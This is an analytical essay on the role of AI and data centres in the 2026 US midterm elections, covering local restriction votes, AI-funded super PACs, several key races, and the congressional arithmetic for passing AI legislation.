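Some communities voted on data centres directly. Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and the side that wanted restrictions won 40, according to Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers*. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town with fewer than 1,000 residents, which voted against requiring public hearings for large industrial projects. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gave a later count of 44 successful restrictions.

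Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that the restrictions on data centres varied widely, from bans to zoning rules. Reports that all these places banned data centres are therefore wrong. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed bans, with 76% and 77% of the vote, but Oxford County in Maine only paused development for 180 days, and voters in Morgan, Illinois, only advised officials to impose restrictions.

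The places that voted were not typical either. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so many of these communities probably already had organised opponents. Still, a ban is stronger evidence than a poll response, because the people of Urbana gave up any jobs and tax revenue a data centre would have brought.

Most opponents of data centres seem to have had local reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

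If that 13% also applied to the 23% of voters who called AI and data centres crucial, distrust of AI would have been crucial to about 3% of the electorate. This estimate is very rough, because people who care most about the subject may have different reasons from everyone else. Distrust of AI also includes dislike of the people who own it, so fear of a catastrophe may have influenced even fewer voters.

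Electricity had become a national issue well before the election. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported in March that electricity prices had risen 6.9% in 2025 and that data centres accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in demand. It also reported that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce employment. Noah Daponte-Smith, a political analyst quoted in the article, expected AI to be "background music" in 2026, making people more anxious about the economy without dominating the campaign.

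### Did AI help the Democrats win?

Some Democrats who criticised data centres won important races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centres and defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott.

But Abbott had already turned against data centres himself and announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, also changed his position and lost. Voters may not have believed them or had other reasons to vote for a Democrat.

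Voters had plenty of reasons besides AI to back Democrats. In the AP's version of the shared exit poll, about two thirds of voters said that Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of these voters backed a Democrat for the House. Voters who did both made up about 53% of the electorate, enough for a majority even without AI as an issue. Petrol also cost more than on any previous election day. The exit poll gives little support to the view of one investment analyst, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

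AI could still have added to the Democrats' lead. In The Conversation's August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party loyalty, ideology and demographics. However, people who already disliked Trump may have come to oppose data centres because of his enthusiasm for them. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned against data centres with Democrats in similar districts who did not. If the first group gained more ground since the previous election, the issue probably won votes.

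### Two groups with AI money

Two donor networks tried to influence the election over AI. Both used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A single, light set of national AI rules in place of state laws | More transparency from developers, controls on chip exports and no federal override of state laws |
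| Main donors | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety, including Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected, in early counts | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The spending and election results come from NDTV Profit, and the aims partly from HR NEWS (2026). Scripps News (2026) reports that Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. According to HR NEWS, Anthropic gave money on the condition that the group not spend it on elections, though a donation like this can free up other money for campaigning. The contest was therefore largely between two parts of the AI industry, each with a commercial interest in the rules.

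Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so the difference is almost no evidence of which group had more influence. Both groups could have had these win rates without changing any votes. Suppose that, regardless of outside spending, candidates win 97% of the time in safe seats and half the time in close races. A group that backed 36 candidates in safe seats and 12 in close races could then expect about 41 of its 48 candidates to win, or 85%. A group that backed 3 in safe seats and 14 in close races could expect about 10 of 17 to win, or 59%.

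Both groups mostly stayed out of close races in November. According to HR NEWS, an analysis by The Intercept found that by late October the groups had spent $50.7 million on party primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

A win also doesn't mean the candidate agrees with Leading the Future. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal safeguards for AI. The group may still gain from having access to these politicians, but it has not filled Congress with opponents of regulation.

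The money may also have caused a backlash. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the group's role in a New York primary.

### Four contests

That primary, held in Manhattan in June, was the most expensive fight between the two networks. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million for him, depending on the count. With 85% of the vote counted, he trailed Micah Lasher 35% to 39.1%.

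This was the clearest test of the four because it was a contest between Democrats, so the national swing to their party can't explain the result. But Lasher had the support of New York's governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. AI groups also spent more for Bores than against him. Bores's defeat doesn't show that voters opposed AI safety, or that industry money beat him. Bores thought the attacks had drawn attention to AI, which his opponents didn't want.

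Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI law, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's help. The city is so heavily Democratic that he hardly needed the national swing. His victory shows that a politician can regulate AI companies and still win in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. But voters there also knew him for his many years in state politics, so we can't tell how much his work on AI helped.

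Manny Rutinel won a much more competitive House seat in Colorado, also with support from Public First. He made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. However, the Republican he replaced had won by less than one percentage point in 2024, so a small national swing could have been enough for Rutinel to win. The Colorado law he helped to write was mainly about discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, so people could have voted for him because they wanted AI regulated, without fearing a loss of control over it.

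In South Carolina, Republican Senator Darline Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Miller and colleagues report that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham in the final weeks. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, took her defeat as a sign that "being pro-data center can't help you".

The group stepped in when Graham already looked vulnerable, so its support for her may have been a result of her problems more than a cause. Andrews campaigned on technology policies that included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. The result shows that $4.8 million couldn't save a Republican in a terrible year for the party, but not that voters in South Carolina chose a senator because of AI safety.

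### How many votes does a law need?

Politicians may act on what they think the election meant, even if researchers later find that AI moved few votes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on AI more than they feared the industry's money. But that fear would have to produce enough support in both chambers to pass a law.

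When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats and their allies will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. On 1 December they had at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House, with three still undecided. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need at each step if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
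| Close debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Most bills can't reach a final vote in the Senate until 60 senators agree to end debate. Some budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but the Senate's rules make it hard to include safety regulations in them. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would require two thirds of each chamber, including a quarter of Senate Republicans and almost a fifth of House Republicans.

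It is therefore much easier to block a bill than to pass one. Opponents can do it with 41 senators, or with a presidential veto and 34 senators to sustain it. Leading the Future doesn't need a Congress that shares its views, as long as enough Republicans stay on its side. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded advocates of regulation that they would need 60 votes in the Senate.

Getting support from four Republican senators is possible. Josh Hawley, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Rounds have all sponsored bipartisan AI-related bills. But Hawley's bill concerns liability for hacking by AI agents, Capito's deals with energy projects and the cost of data centres, and Rounds's would set up a commission on how AI affects workers. A majority for action on AI could include several smaller groups that want different things.

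Electricity costs may be the easiest subject to agree on. According to Crowell & Moring, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance Capito's bill, which would protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. That is more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But some senators may have supported the bill because it also changes the rules for energy permits.

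Congress could also avoid a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill that the president badly wants to sign. Lawmakers from both parties are trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, support the idea. Safety rules for American developers would be harder to pass this way if Trump saw them as a threat to the industry.

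### What has the next Congress promised?

Several Democrats want to go well beyond disclosure. Ted Lieu plans to push for a law requiring companies to keep a way to shut down their AI systems and allowing the government to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Mark Warner wants a federal standards agency to test advanced models. Wiener has proposed safety standards that outsiders would verify, with fines for violations. Two newly elected Michigan Democrats would go further. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat, wants to ban superintelligence and AI that designs its own successors, and William Lawrence, who won a House seat, called for a pause in AI development.

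Republicans have promised less, but some are interested in safety. Nathaniel Moran of Texas will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus is an informal group of more than two dozen lawmakers who plan to help write bills and quickly investigate serious AI failures. It can let Republicans work on AI safety without joining a Democratic campaign, but it cannot approve legislation.

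Democrats also disagree about who should write the laws. Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, said in October that he might create a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some future committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

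This dispute could affect how fast Congress acts. A frontier AI bill can cover commerce, national security, energy and the courts, so several committees may claim jurisdiction, and each can delay it. A single committee could build expertise and work faster, though companies would need to lobby fewer people.

Trump remains the largest obstacle. In March, however, his administration asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to AP. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggests that Democrats try to fit their proposals to this list. That might produce a law Trump would sign, but none of the five aims deals directly with catastrophic risk.

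The president can't veto a congressional investigation, and from January Democrats will control the committees, which can demand documents and make executives testify. They have said they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among other subjects. An investigation can't make a developer slow down, but it could reveal whether a company kept its promises.

State governments may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Hinojosa's promised moratorium could be especially important because Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the US by 2030. Developers might build elsewhere. But if enough other places also refuse data centres, computing power will grow more slowly, and voters who wanted lower electricity bills could slow AI development without having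 asked for that.
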